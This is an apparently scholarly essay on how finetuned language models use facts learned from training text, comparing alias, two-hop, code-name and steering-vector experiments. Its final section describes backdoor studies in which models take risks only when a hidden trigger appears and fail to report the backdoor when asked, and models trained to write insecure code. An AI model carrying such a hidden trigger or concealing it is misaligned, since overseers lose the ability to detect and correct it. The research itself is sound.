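Karmim and colleagues' result doesn't settle the matter for Andoria, because they added their texts during original training, not finetuning, and the texts combined two facts, whereas Zhang's multiple-choice questions each use one. For single facts, practice answering questions about some people can help a model answer questions about others, as it did when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions into their biographies. Practice with questions could therefore have made each of Zhang's facts easier to retrieve, which would have made the two-fact questions easier too.

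Zhang and colleagues also tested facts recently added to Wikipedia. On questions that combined several facts, LLaMA 3 8B scored 61.3% after training on the original statements and 74.6% after training on indirect text. The gain is much smaller than with the invented countries, and it comes from the same templates, so the same two explanations apply.

An overlap audit would catch another weakness in the indirect text. Copperton has no advantage over the other three cities within a single passage, but across the file it appears with Andoria more often than any other city, because the templates always include the right city and draw the others at random. If they draw evenly from the 19 other capitals, each of those appears in about 3 ÷ 19 ≈ 16% of Andoria's passages, while Copperton appears in all of them. A model could still learn from co-occurrence that Andoria goes with Copperton. Using the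 same four cities in every passage about Andoria would remove the difference.

### Breaking the pairing between Pangolin and German

An experimenter can apply the same idea to the chatbot descriptions by adding a second chatbot, say Ocelot, which answers in Finnish. Every training text mentions both chatbots and both languages, as in "Pangolin answers in German and Ocelot in Finnish". "Pangolin" and "Ocelot" then have the same lift for "German", and a model that has learned only which words share a document should be equally likely to answer in German or Finnish under either name.

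The model could still rely on word order, since "Pangolin" is the only name before "German" in that sentence. Some texts should put both names first, with the wrong one nearer to "German", for example "Of Pangolin and Ocelot, the first replies in German and the second in Finnish". If the model still matches each name to its language, simple co-occurrence can't explain it. These texts are harder to learn from than ordinary paraphrases, so the experimenter should use them in a separate training run and include a recall test. A model that fails both the recall test and the German test probably hasn't learned the descriptions.

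A second version of this check uses negation. The experimenter takes Pangolin's 300 paraphrases, changes the name to a third chatbot's, and edits each sentence to say that this chatbot never answers in German. Both names now appear with "German" equally often. If the model answers in German under both names, the negation isn't affecting its answers. The Andoria results suggest that this happens often, so the test is demanding, and passing it is strong evidence against word association.

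A negation ratio needs no extra training text, only access to the model's probabilities:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{German}\mid\text{"The language Pangolin uses is"})}{p(\text{German}\mid\text{"The language Pangolin never uses is"})}$$

Neither wording should occur in the training text. The experimenter should also run the same comparison on facts the model certainly knew beforehand. If "not" and "never" make little difference for those facts either, a ratio near 0 for Pangolin reflects a general weakness with negation, and the experimenter can't infer from it how the model stored the description.

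### Distractor names

A distractor name is a name in the prompt that should not trigger the tested behaviour. The simplest test replaces Pangolin with a name that did not appear in training and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. If the model still answers in German, something other than the name Pangolin is the trigger.

A fuller check of the seven chatbots of 2023 would pair every name with every kind of input. A country given under Raccoon's name should not produce a calling code, since Raccoon's task is to give antonyms. If it does, the model has learned to give calling codes whenever the input is a country, and Aardvark's score of 0.6 has little to do with what the model learned about Aardvark.

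An even harder test puts two names in one prompt. For example, the prompt might describe Pangolin and Ocelot both receiving a question about the weather, and end with "Ocelot:". A model that has learned what each chatbot does should answer in Finnish, whereas lexical matching predicts at least some German because the prompt also contains "Pangolin".

Berglund and colleagues checked other names in a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding certain outputs. They first trained LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions, then asked it for film reviews as Pangolin and gave a large reward for German. After 500 training steps, 88% of its replies were in German. They also prompted it as Barracuda, which they had described as speaking French and shown doing so in demonstrations, and as Narwhal, which in this experiment they had described as speaking Spanish.

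German became more common under all three names, but the increase was about ten times smaller for Barracuda than for Pangolin, and even smaller for Narwhal. The response therefore depended mostly on the name, with some leakage. This result is more useful as an example of how to measure leakage than as evidence of how the model used the descriptions, because the reward directly trained the model to produce German after "Pangolin". Spanish replies as Narwhal also rose, from 0.01% to 0.15%, although Spanish was never rewarded. The researchers see this as circumstantial evidence of a slight tendency to follow each chatbot's own description.

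### Arbitrary pairings as a control

A model that passes these checks may still be following an association between descriptions and behaviour that has nothing to do with meaning. *Generalization or Hallucination?* used training text that gave each invented person one attribute, such as a city, and gave a fifth of them a second attribute that always went with the first, such as a language. The researchers then asked for the second attribute of everyone else and recorded where the expected answer ranked among ten candidates, with 0 as the top rank. Random ordering would give an average rank of 4.5.

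Llama-3-8B's average score (lower is better) was 0.00 when the cities had their real languages, 1.18 when the researchers had shuffled the languages, and 0.63 when the pairs linked a sport to a kind of music. It learned the arbitrary links nearly as well as the sensible one, and four examples of each pair could be enough. The effect varied between models, and Qwen-2-7B averaged 4.55 on the shuffled languages, no better than random.

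Auxiliary demonstrations can create such links. If the training text describes several chatbots as made in Oslo and shows each of them replying in rhyme, a model may also rhyme when it plays a new chatbot from Oslo. An experimenter can include this meaningless pairing and compare it with a meaningful one, such as chatbots described as poets that reply in rhyme. If the model rhymes more often with the meaningful pairing, only the difference is evidence that it uses the description's meaning, and some of that difference could come from associations between "poet" and rhyme that the model already had.

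## Testing through an alias

As long as the prompt contains "Pangolin", a model can pass by associating that name with German. In Experiment 1c, Berglund and colleagues replaced each chatbot's name in the prompt with an alias, such as "Latent's AI assistant". This made it a two-hop test, because the model needed two learned facts, which chatbot the alias refers to and what that chatbot does. Scores fell almost to zero, with one exception, and both the failures and the exception are hard to interpret.

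### Link documents and alias demonstrations

Experiment 1c kept all the descriptions and demonstrations from Experiment 1b. Berglund and colleagues gave each chatbot two aliases, usually one based on its maker and one on a feature. Pangolin, for instance, was also "the AI assistant with a 64k context window". They wrote five versions of each sentence linking a chatbot to an alias by hand, then had ChatGPT expand them with the same request and filter as before. This produced 200 link documents per chatbot, none of which mentioned the chatbot's task.

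They also added demonstrations in which the three auxiliary chatbots went by their aliases. One tells the model that it is "Reshape's memory efficient AI assistant model". A line marked as thinking then reasons that this assistant must be Barracuda and that Barracuda speaks French, and the reply is "Bien". The demonstrations thus write out both steps that the model has to take silently in the test. With 25 wordings of each alias and two examples per wording, the training set came to

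$$300\times10+50\times3+200\times10+50\times3=5{,}300\ \text{documents}.$$

The best score was 9%, from LLaMA-13B, which had scored 23% when the prompt used the chatbots' names. The score is an average over seven chatbots, so a 63% success rate on one of them would be enough to produce it. Most results were close to zero in every prompt format, except on the German task. When the prompt gave the question after the word "Input" and then the alias followed by a colon, GPT-3 models answered most test questions in German. Without the German task, only two prompt formats gave scores above zero.

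The word order in the link documents may have made the test harder. The model has to recall the name from the alias, and if the Reversal Curse applies here, only sentences that put the alias first train it to do that. One published link document recommends "the Pangolin model from Latent" to anyone who wants a 64k context window. The context window comes before the name and Latent comes after it, so the document may help with the context-window alias and do almost nothing for the Latent alias. An experimenter should count the alias-first sentences separately for each alias.

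### The German exception

Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain the German replies. The prompt contains neither "Pangolin" nor "German", and no link document mentions the task. The model must therefore have combined a link document with a description to answer in German.

This holds only if the model wouldn't have answered in German anyway. Finetuning on hundreds of sentences about a German-speaking chatbot, along with demonstrations of short English questions answered in another language, might make a model more likely to switch languages whatever assistant it is playing. One hint that something like this happened is that the instructions for marking Albatross's answers are to disregard replies in French, and they include an example of one, presumably because some models gave such replies. But a general tendency to switch languages should have favoured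 French, the language in the published demonstrations, so the German replies suggest that Pangolin's descriptions had some influence.

The experiment already included most of what was needed to check the alias's effect, since Quokka, which should always reply with its fixed sentence, received the same user questions as Pangolin. If GPT-3 answered in German as the assistant from Pangolin's maker but not as the assistant from Quokka's maker, the alias must have made the difference. Berglund and colleagues did not report this comparison, or any test with an alias that had no link to Pangolin.

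In the one-hop test, which puts the chatbot's name in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model never answered in German as Pangolin in the default format. This is puzzling because a model that gets from the alias to the name and then to German should do at least as well when it starts from the name. The two results don't contradict each other, since the published breakdown by chatbot covers only the default format, but a name test in the format where the alias test succeeded would have been informative.

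### A chain of two associations

Even if the model did combine the two documents, it could have done so by association alone. The prompt and the description share no distinctive words, but the link documents pair "Latent", which appears in the prompt, with "Pangolin", which appears near "German" in the descriptions. A model that has learned only these two pairings could get from "Latent" to "German" without representing a company, a product or the fact that one makes the other. The alias test rules out one-step lexical matching, but not this chain of two associations.

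The size of the score doesn't help to identify a chain. If the model goes through the name, its alias score should be roughly

$$p(\text{German}\mid\text{alias})\approx p(\text{Pangolin}\mid\text{alias})\times p(\text{German}\mid\text{Pangolin}).$$

If the link works 90% of the time and the name score is 40%, their product is 36%. But the same formula describes a model that has learned that Latent makes Pangolin and retrieves what Pangolin does. To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs prompts or training texts whose words and meaning point to different answers.

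The easiest way to test for an association chain is to change the relation in the prompt, which requires no new training. "Latent's receptionist is given the input 'What's the weather like?'" still contains "Latent", so a model relying on an association chain should answer in German, while a model that has learned which company makes which chatbot should answer in English. The comparison works best with several relations, such as Latent's lawyer, landlord and customers, in case one happens to suggest a chatbot.

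A more demanding test changes the relation in the training text. A second company, Orbis, makes Pangolin, and the link documents say things like "Latent tried to buy Pangolin, but Orbis still makes it". Both companies appear near "Pangolin" equally often. If the model answers in German as Orbis's assistant but not as Latent's, it has used what the sentences say about the two companies. A few sentences should mention Orbis first, so that the model can't rely on which company's name is closer to "Pangolin".

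A third kind of alias works by exclusion. Suppose that Latent makes both Pangolin, which answers in German and has a 64k context window, and Ocelot, which answers in Finnish and has a smaller window. "The Latent assistant without a 64k context window" is Ocelot, but "Latent" and "64k" are both associated with Pangolin. A Finnish reply would be strong evidence against a chain of associations. A German reply would be weaker evidence for one, unless the model handles negation correctly in similar prompts about real products.

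A model that passes all these tests has learned more than which words occur together. It might still answer by first linking the alias to the name, and its answers alone can't show whether it does.

### Recalling both facts and failing to combine them

A failed alias test is just as ambiguous, because a model can learn both facts and still be unable to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by Balesni, Korbak and Evans demonstrates this most clearly, using invented people instead of chatbots. Each of its 693 triplets consists of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model must then name, without a chain of thought, the city where Russ's spouse was born.

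The training text worded every question and answer in 30 ways. For 450 triplets it also included the two-hop questions, with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243 it included only the separate facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans finetuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and could usually combine them when allowed to write out the steps. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance on the 243 held-out triplets. For the two open models, the loss on the correct city was about the same as the loss on a city picked at random from the other answers, so these models weren't close to the right answer.

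The result changed when the researchers changed where the models had met the facts.

| Where the model met the two facts | Direct answers to two-hop questions |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one known from original training | About 20% correct |

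In the last row, the invented facts linked fictional people to real things, such as a favourite programming language, and the question was about the real thing, such as who created that language. Llama 3 8B could recall roughly 65% of the real facts, so the 20% result means it succeeded in about a third of the cases where it could have.

A model that succeeds when both facts are in one document may not be reasoning at all. The researchers point out that "Russ" and "Showing" then appear in the same text, so the model can learn to go straight from one to the other. When they separated the two relevant facts with facts about ten other triplets, accuracy fell back to chance.

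Experiment 1c belongs in the first row. Both of its facts were invented, they appeared in separate documents, and the models were much weaker than GPT-4o. These results would lead us to expect scores near zero even from a model that had learned each fact well.

The same results also make the association chain less plausible. "Russ" and "Showing" were connected through "Hay", just as "Latent" and "German" are connected through "Pangolin". The models recalled both links but still gave "Showing" no more probability than other cities. Evidently, associations learned in finetuning don't combine automatically. They can in some settings, judging by the model that started recommending whisky after Hahm and colleagues trained it on a different habit, but that experiment involved habits and demonstrations instead of names and facts.

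### A word to say or a thing to reason about

Balesni, Korbak and Evans first suspected that the models stored the facts in the wrong layers. A model's layers run in order, so it can't use Hay's birthplace if that fact is stored in an earlier layer than the one that identifies Hay as Russ's spouse. The researchers forced the fact about the spouse into layers 0 to 12 and the fact about the birthplace into layers 12 to 24, but this didn't help. Extra training to make the model represent "Hay" internally when it read "Russ's spouse" didn't help on new questions either.

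Their remaining hypothesis is that the internal representation of the spouse's name that works as an output may not work as an input. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay", but to answer the two-hop question, the model must use "Hay" as the input to the next lookup.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested a similar idea by finetuning models on false facts about real subjects, for instance that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan, and then asking two-hop questions, such as who is the head of state of that person's country. The models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. They had answered 51% to 54% correctly with the original, true facts.

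Shi then took the original model's internal state as it read "Japan" in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan" and copied it into the finetuned model at the end of the phrase describing the person's country, changing nothing else. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on fill-in versions of the questions from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 54%. Copying in the state for an unrelated country gave at most 20%. The model could therefore take the second step, but finetuning had taught it to say "Japan" without teaching it to reason about Japan as the person's country.

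An experimenter with an open model could use this technique to find out why an alias test failed. After finetuning, the model reads "This is about Pangolin", and the experimenter copies its state at "Pangolin" to the last word of "Latent's AI assistant". If the model now answers in German, it had a usable description of Pangolin but had failed to link the alias to it. If it still answers in English, the description may be the problem. Copying Ocelot's state should produce Finnish, which would confirm that the state carries information about a particular chatbot. The state has to be copied into the early or middle layers, because Shi found that copying into later layers is too late for the second step. The technique might work less well for Pangolin than for Japan, which the model knew from its original training.

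The same measurements would help interpret successful tests. If the alias and the name put the model into nearly the same state, and replacing that state changes the reply, then both expressions lead to a common representation. This evidence is about as close as current methods come to observing the concept itself, but it can't show whether the model went from the alias to that representation by way of the name.

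Other studies have found similar failures with different causes. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that a model may correctly retrieve the middle entity but then not use it in its higher layers. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained small models from scratch and asked two-hop questions whose middle entity appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard model answered almost none of them. Pangolin is in the same position in Experiment 1c, because the alias demonstrations cover only the auxiliary chatbots.

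A model may also be bad at two-step questions in general. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu put everything the model needed into a prompt of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asked for a birth year. Even models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, were right at most about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. If a model can't do this task, its alias score is very weak evidence of what it learned from finetuning.

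### Why the Andoria models did better

These failures seem to conflict with the Andoria experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues got 92.5% on questions that combined two invented facts, also without a chain of thought. The indirect training text can't be the only reason for the difference, because even plain text gave only 38.8%, compared with 5% for guessing among 20 animals.

The most obvious difference is that Zhang and colleagues taught 40 facts, while the triplet experiment taught nearly 1,400. Connecting facts may be much easier for a model when there are so few. Zhang and colleagues also trained on the plain text until the loss could hardly fall further, while Balesni, Korbak and Evans went through their data once. Longer training is a less likely explanation, because Balesni, Korbak and Evans found in preliminary runs that neither the number of passes nor the learning rate accounted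 for the gap between their fully invented facts and their partly real ones.

Shi's results suggest why the indirect text may have helped, though nobody has tested this explanation. The plain text trains the model to output "Copperton", while the indirect text trains it to connect Andoria with a city it has just read about, which is closer to what the second step requires.

The rival explanation for the results with the indirect text is that the models practiced answering questions. The triplet experiment is some evidence against this, because its models trained on thousands of worked two-hop questions and still failed on new triplets. But the multiple-choice practice in the Andoria text covered the tested facts themselves, which could make a difference.

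An experimenter could write the links in an alias test in the same indirect way, for instance "Pangolin was built in Oslo and Ocelot in Lima. Latent's assistant was built in Oslo." The cities should change from document to document so that they don't become aliases too. If indirect links raise the alias score while plain ones don't, the plain links were the obstacle.

### Newer models and real facts

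Models have become much better at silent two-hop reasoning since 2023, at least with facts from their original training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required them to answer immediately. Some prompts ended with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, which lets a model do more computation without writing anything useful.

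| Model | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler | 60% | 34% |

Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are a little less certain because that model has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

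GPT-4 was much stronger than the GPT-3 models in Experiment 1c, yet it still failed on more than 90% of two-hop questions about real facts, so it would have been surprising if GPT-3 had done well with invented facts. Even the models in the table are no longer the newest, and an experimenter repeating the alias test today could use one that is much better at two-hop questions than GPT-3. Filler nearly doubled Opus 4's two-hop score, so adding it to the alias prompt would be a useful extra condition and easy to include.

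But better two-hop reasoning about real facts may not carry over to invented ones. GPT-4o remained at chance on the invented triplets, and there seem to be no published results on them for the newest models. An experimenter can measure both abilities by asking the finetuned model two-hop questions about real facts, like Greenblatt's, alongside the alias prompts. If the model does well on the real facts and badly on the aliases, the problem is probably in how finetuning stored the links.

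### Aliases that the model already knows

The simplest way around this problem is to use an alias that the model learned in its original training. Suppose the experimenter invents a chatbot that plays Mark Twain and answers in Finnish. The new training text always calls him Mark Twain, and the test prompt asks for a reply from the chatbot that plays Samuel Clemens. The model doesn't need link documents, because it has already learned that the two names refer to the same man. If it answers in English, the failure is more likely to mean that it tied the new fact to the words "Mark Twain".

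Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) used a test of this kind in knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a trained model. Their paper, *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits with questions about what should change as a result. In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. In the subject-aliasing test, the model is then asked for the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, the musician's full name. The aliases come from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

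Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% for every model and editing method. Accuracy was much lower on questions that combined the edit with another fact. On these questions, GPT-2's average accuracy ranged from 14% to 39%, depending on the method and on whether the new fact came first or last.

The high alias scores are not very strong evidence of a concept, because a model could match "Prince Roger Nelson" to "Prince" by the shared word alone. Many Wikidata aliases are longer or shorter forms of the same name, so anyone using this test should report scores separately for aliases that share no words with the original name. Nishida and colleagues' results suggest that those scores would be lower.

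*SUIT* (2025) repeated the benchmark on 100 edits about popular subjects. Two of its three editing methods scored 100% on aliases. The third, an older method called MEMIT, scored 13%, but the edited model also lost most of its other correct facts about the subjects, so MEMIT had probably damaged it more widely. All three methods scored zero on questions such as "Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records?", where the model has to recognise Prince from a description before it can use the edit.

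The alias "Latent's AI assistant" is a description. It identifies Pangolin through a relation, as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" identifies Prince. A model that has linked a fact to all of someone's names might still fail when given a description. But a very common description can work like a name. Greenblatt left out questions about "the 17th US president" because models have read that phrase next to Andrew Johnson's name so often that identifying him hardly requires a separate step. An experimenter could therefore test a name, such as "Samuel Clemens", and a description, such as "the author of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*", and report the two scores separately.

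A test with a known alias starts from the familiar fact and ends with the invented one. The partly real questions in the triplet experiment used the opposite order, but Shi tested the order an alias test needs. On questions that started from a known fact and ended in the newly trained one, models given ordinary finetuning answered correctly 81% to 89% of the time. This is encouraging, but Shi trained a separate copy of the model on each new fact for 40 passes, which may make it give the new answer too readily. The finetuned models kept only 26% to 42% of their correct answers to the same question about other subjects. For example, after learning that one person's new country is Japan, a model may start calling other people Japanese too.

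With a known alias, unlike an invented one, there is also a risk that the model already connects it with the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, removed every question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training, as with Scarlett Johansson and the United States. The Twain chatbot answers in Finnish because Twain wrote a famous essay complaining about the German language, so "Samuel Clemens" might lead a model towards German without any finetuning. Running the alias prompts on the model before finetuning would reveal most such connections.

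In RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues also kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, and only edits that had worked. To do the same in the Twain example, an experimenter would drop any alias that the original model can't identify, and any chatbot whose task the finetuned model can't perform under its trained name. A failure on the remaining cases would be much more informative than the 9% in Experiment 1c.

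With these precautions, an alias from the model's original training is a fairer test than an invented one of whether the model can use a fact about something without the words in which it learned the fact. The model could still be following a chain of associations, since "Clemens" and "Twain" also appear together very often, so the tests that change the relation are still necessary. Invented aliases are still useful as a harder test. Success would be more impressive, though we would learn little from failure.

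### Controls for an alias test

Before interpreting any alias score, the experimenter should ask the finetuned model which chatbot Latent makes, going from company to chatbot, and what Pangolin does. It is also worth asking the full alias question with written reasoning allowed. A model that answers all three correctly but fails the direct test is in the same position as the models that knew about Russ and Hay.

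Four controls help establish what a German reply means. In the main training run, Latent makes Pangolin, and Orbis makes Ocelot, which answers in Finnish.

| Control | What changes | Result if the model uses the link |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinked alias | The prompt names the assistant of Veltro, a company with no link to any chatbot | English |
| Swapped links | In a second training run, Latent makes Ocelot and Orbis makes Pangolin | Finnish for Latent, German for Orbis |
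| Alias defined in the prompt | The prompt first says which company makes which chatbot | German for Latent, more often than without the definition |
| Translated name | The prompt gives Pangolin's name in another language | Depends on how the model treats product names |

The unlinked alias measures how often the model answers in German regardless of which assistant it is playing. Veltro should appear in the training text about as often as Latent, for example in articles about its offices, because a model may treat a completely unfamiliar company differently. This control takes almost no extra work, and it would have settled much of the uncertainty about the German replies in Experiment 1c.

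Swapping the links is stronger, because the test prompt stays exactly the same. The experimenter compares two models:

$$\Delta=p(\text{German}\mid\text{Latent, which makes Pangolin})-p(\text{German}\mid\text{Latent, which makes Ocelot})$$

If "Latent" sounds German, or the prompt format encourages a change of language, both terms rise equally, so their difference doesn't change. A large difference shows that the reply depends on the link documents, but not that the model understood them, since swapping the links also swaps which names appear together. The test requires a second finetuning run, or several if the experimenter repeats each one with different random seeds.

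Defining the alias in the prompt supplies the first fact, so the test covers only the second. If the model still answers in English after reading that Latent makes Pangolin, learning the link better would probably not have helped. A German reply shows that the model originally failed on the first fact, but it isn't evidence of a concept, because the prompt now contains "Pangolin". Including Ocelot and Orbis in the definition forces the model to choose between two names, but current models should find that easy. Claude Opus 4.5 answered Greenblatt's two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly when the prompt contained repeated tables of all the relevant facts.

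A translated name is a known alias that usually shares no letters with the original, but the experimenter has to choose the language carefully. The German word for a pangolin, *Schuppentier*, could produce a German reply just because it is German. The French and Spanish words don't work either, since they are almost identical to the English one. The Chinese word, 穿山甲, avoids both problems, though it may make the model answer in Chinese. The experimenter can compare it with the Chinese word for an ocelot, which should have the same side effect but lead to Finnish.

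A German reply to the Chinese name would be good evidence that the fact isn't tied to the letters of "Pangolin". An English reply would be much weaker evidence that it is. Companies don't usually translate product names, so a model that had learned what Pangolin is could reasonably treat a chatbot with a Chinese name as a different one.

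## Testing with code names and triggers absent from training

A model can still connect an alias for Pangolin to the name, through link documents or something it already knew. Some researchers go further and refer to a familiar thing only by a meaningless code name, while others leave the name out of the prompt altogether. These two changes test different abilities. In a code-name test, the trigger is a string that appeared many times in training and only the answer is new, whereas in a prompt without the name, the trigger is new too.

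### A city known only by a number

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, finetuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by numbers. In one training example, the question is how far City 50337 is from Sydney, and the answer is 16,900 km. City 50337 is Paris, but none of the training examples include that fact. After training, the researchers asked the model which city it was, which country it was in and what people eat there.

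They compared each hidden city with 500 known ones, asking for both the distance and the direction in five phrasings. Comparisons among the hidden cities added a few more examples, including each city's distance to itself:

$$500\times2\times5+(4\times2+1)\times5=5{,}045\ \text{examples per hidden city}$$

The model trained on all 25,225 examples once. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance so that the model couldn't match it to a memorised figure. They also left out known cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one, because including them would have revealed the answer.

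The 2,000 km rule also makes lexical matching a poor way to identify City 50337. No example names both Paris and City 50337, but Paris probably does appear with the code names for Tokyo, São Paulo, New York and Lagos. A model that relied on which words appear in the same example should therefore favour almost any large city over Paris.

Across ten training runs, each with different code names, the models named the right city 56% of the time. In multiple-choice questions whose wrong options came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. To detect a general bias towards answering "Paris", the researchers measured how often the models gave that answer for the other code names. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5.

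The setup made the task easier in two ways. Training and test prompts began with the same message explaining that a GPS company gives each city an ID and that the assistant knows the real names, so the model didn't have to discover that City 50337 was a real city. The five cities were also all very famous, because GPT-3.5 tended to favour famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models were choosing from a fairly short list of likely cities, although Treutlein and colleagues report that the models could tell London from Paris.

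GPT-3.5 without finetuning did no better than the baseline when given up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt. The finetuned model is therefore unlikely to be recalling distances during the test and working out the city from them. More likely, training had already connected the code name with Paris.

The same paper replaced the names of 19 arithmetic functions with random six-letter strings and trained models on inputs and outputs. The models could then write a correct definition for most of the simple functions. A harder version had no code names. Each run used two functions out of a possible five, and each training example showed three inputs and outputs from one of the two without identifying which one. The models picked the right pair of functions more often than the baseline, but did poorly. The hidden fact may have been harder to store without a name, though learning two unlabelled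 functions at once is also a harder task. The test prompts were still partly familiar because they kept the format of the training examples.

For Pangolin, the city result is good evidence that a model can connect a name to knowledge that never appeared near it. It gives little evidence about whether the model would respond to anything other than the name, because "City 50337" is the same string in training and testing. An easy extension would be to write the number in words or to ask about "the city whose ID is one less than 50338".

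### Random strings for famous people

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) told the model what each code name stood for, but used almost no ordinary language to do so. They gave 4,000 famous people random strings as aliases and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for "define". Questions used only the alias, so the model had to learn that xyz was a queen.

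The training had two stages. In the first, Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, learned from definitions and questions together. One tag marked definitions that matched the answers, for 1,000 people, and a second tag marked definitions that never matched them, for another 1,000. The second stage introduced new people, 320 for each tag, with definitions but no questions. All the new definitions were true, so the tags differed only in what they had marked in the first stage. The model answered questions about the new people better when their definitions carried the tag that had marked true ones.

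Each new alias had one definition in one wording, which the model saw ten times. The model's success is surprising, because GPT-3 learned nothing usable from hundreds of copies of a chatbot description. The first stage probably helped by giving the model practice in answering thousands of questions using definitions of other people's aliases.

In the first stage, false definitions made the model's answers slightly worse than having no definition, although ignoring them would have made the training answers easier to predict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute this to "association by proximity", because the alias and the wrong name appeared side by side. The difference between the tags suggests that the model can also learn which kinds of text are worth using.

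Two other results weaken the case that the tags came to mean "true" and "false". When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, a third tag, new in the second stage, led to better answers than the trusted one. They could not explain this. They also tried "is" and "is not" as tags without the first stage. The model did better with "is" statements than with "is not" statements when asked who someone was, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country. As in the Andoria experiment, "not" had less effect than its meaning would require.

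The model did very badly when the alias came after the person's name in the definition, as the Reversal Curse predicts. A random string has no meaning that could suggest Cleopatra. The model links it to knowledge about her because of where it appeared in the training text, and another string in the same place would have worked just as well.

### One vector at the code name

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what such training changes inside a model. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Adding weights to a single layer often worked as well as, or better than, adding them to every layer.

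The researchers then recorded what the added weights contributed to the model's internal state at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. The contributions were vectors, or lists of numbers, and nearly all of them lay along the same line, which means that finetuning mostly added varying amounts of one vector.

If so, training that vector directly should work too. For the cities and functions, Wang and colleagues changed the output *h* of one layer only at the code name:

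$$h'_t=\begin{cases}h_t+v & \text{if position }t\text{ belongs to the code name}\\ h_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training adjusts only the vector *v* and leaves the original weights fixed. On the code-name tasks and a risk-taking task, the models answered unfamiliar questions at least as well as the LoRA models. Success depended on the layer. The vector for Tokyo had some effect in layers 14 to 16, while one for the function 3*x* + 2 worked in early layers.

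This is a clear case of a trigger tied to one word activating a general concept. The researchers wrote the rule that adds the vector only at the code name, so a different expression for the city would not receive it. The model can still answer questions about Tokyo that were not in the training text, because the rest of the network already contains the knowledge. As with the Latin triggers for French and German, varied and sensible answers do not rule out a trigger that works purely by matching a string.

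The LoRA models had no such rule, and their added weights pushed in the same direction even in the passage about Nelson. A model trained on one hidden city might therefore answer "Tokyo" for any code name. *Connecting the Dots* guards against this by comparing five code names. An experimenter who trains on only one code name should include an untrained one as a control.

An obvious candidate for the London vector is the model's internal state at "London" minus its state at the code name. That vector worked in early layers, but the learned vectors hardly resembled it. Vectors trained with different random seeds hardly resembled each other either, so apparently several different vectors at the code name can lead to the same answers.

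Wang and colleagues also checked which vocabulary words lay closest to each vector. For a model trained to play safe, these included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The words closest to the Tokyo vector were nonsense, so for the cities, the claim that finetuning reaches a general concept rests on the range of correct answers.

One task used a more usual kind of trigger, called a backdoor. The researchers trained models to take risks when the trigger was present and to play safe otherwise. Both LoRA and a constant vector achieved almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the same type. The vector's success is puzzling because the vector was always present, but the model took risks only when it saw the trigger. The vector may work by directing the model's attention to the trigger when it appears, and preliminary measurements support this. However, the trained models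 did worse than the original model when asked whether they had a backdoor. A model can evidently follow a trigger without being able to report it, so asking a finetuned model what makes it answer in German is an unreliable check.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found single vectors in other tasks. In one task, they trained models to write insecure code and then asked the models whether their code was secure. A directly trained vector produced correct self-descriptions in 87% of responses, compared with 85% for LoRA. The vectors for insecure code and risky decisions were almost unrelated, and substituting one for the other produced correct self-descriptions in only 10% to 22% of responses. The effect of finetuning was therefore specific to each behaviour, not just a general improvement in self-description.

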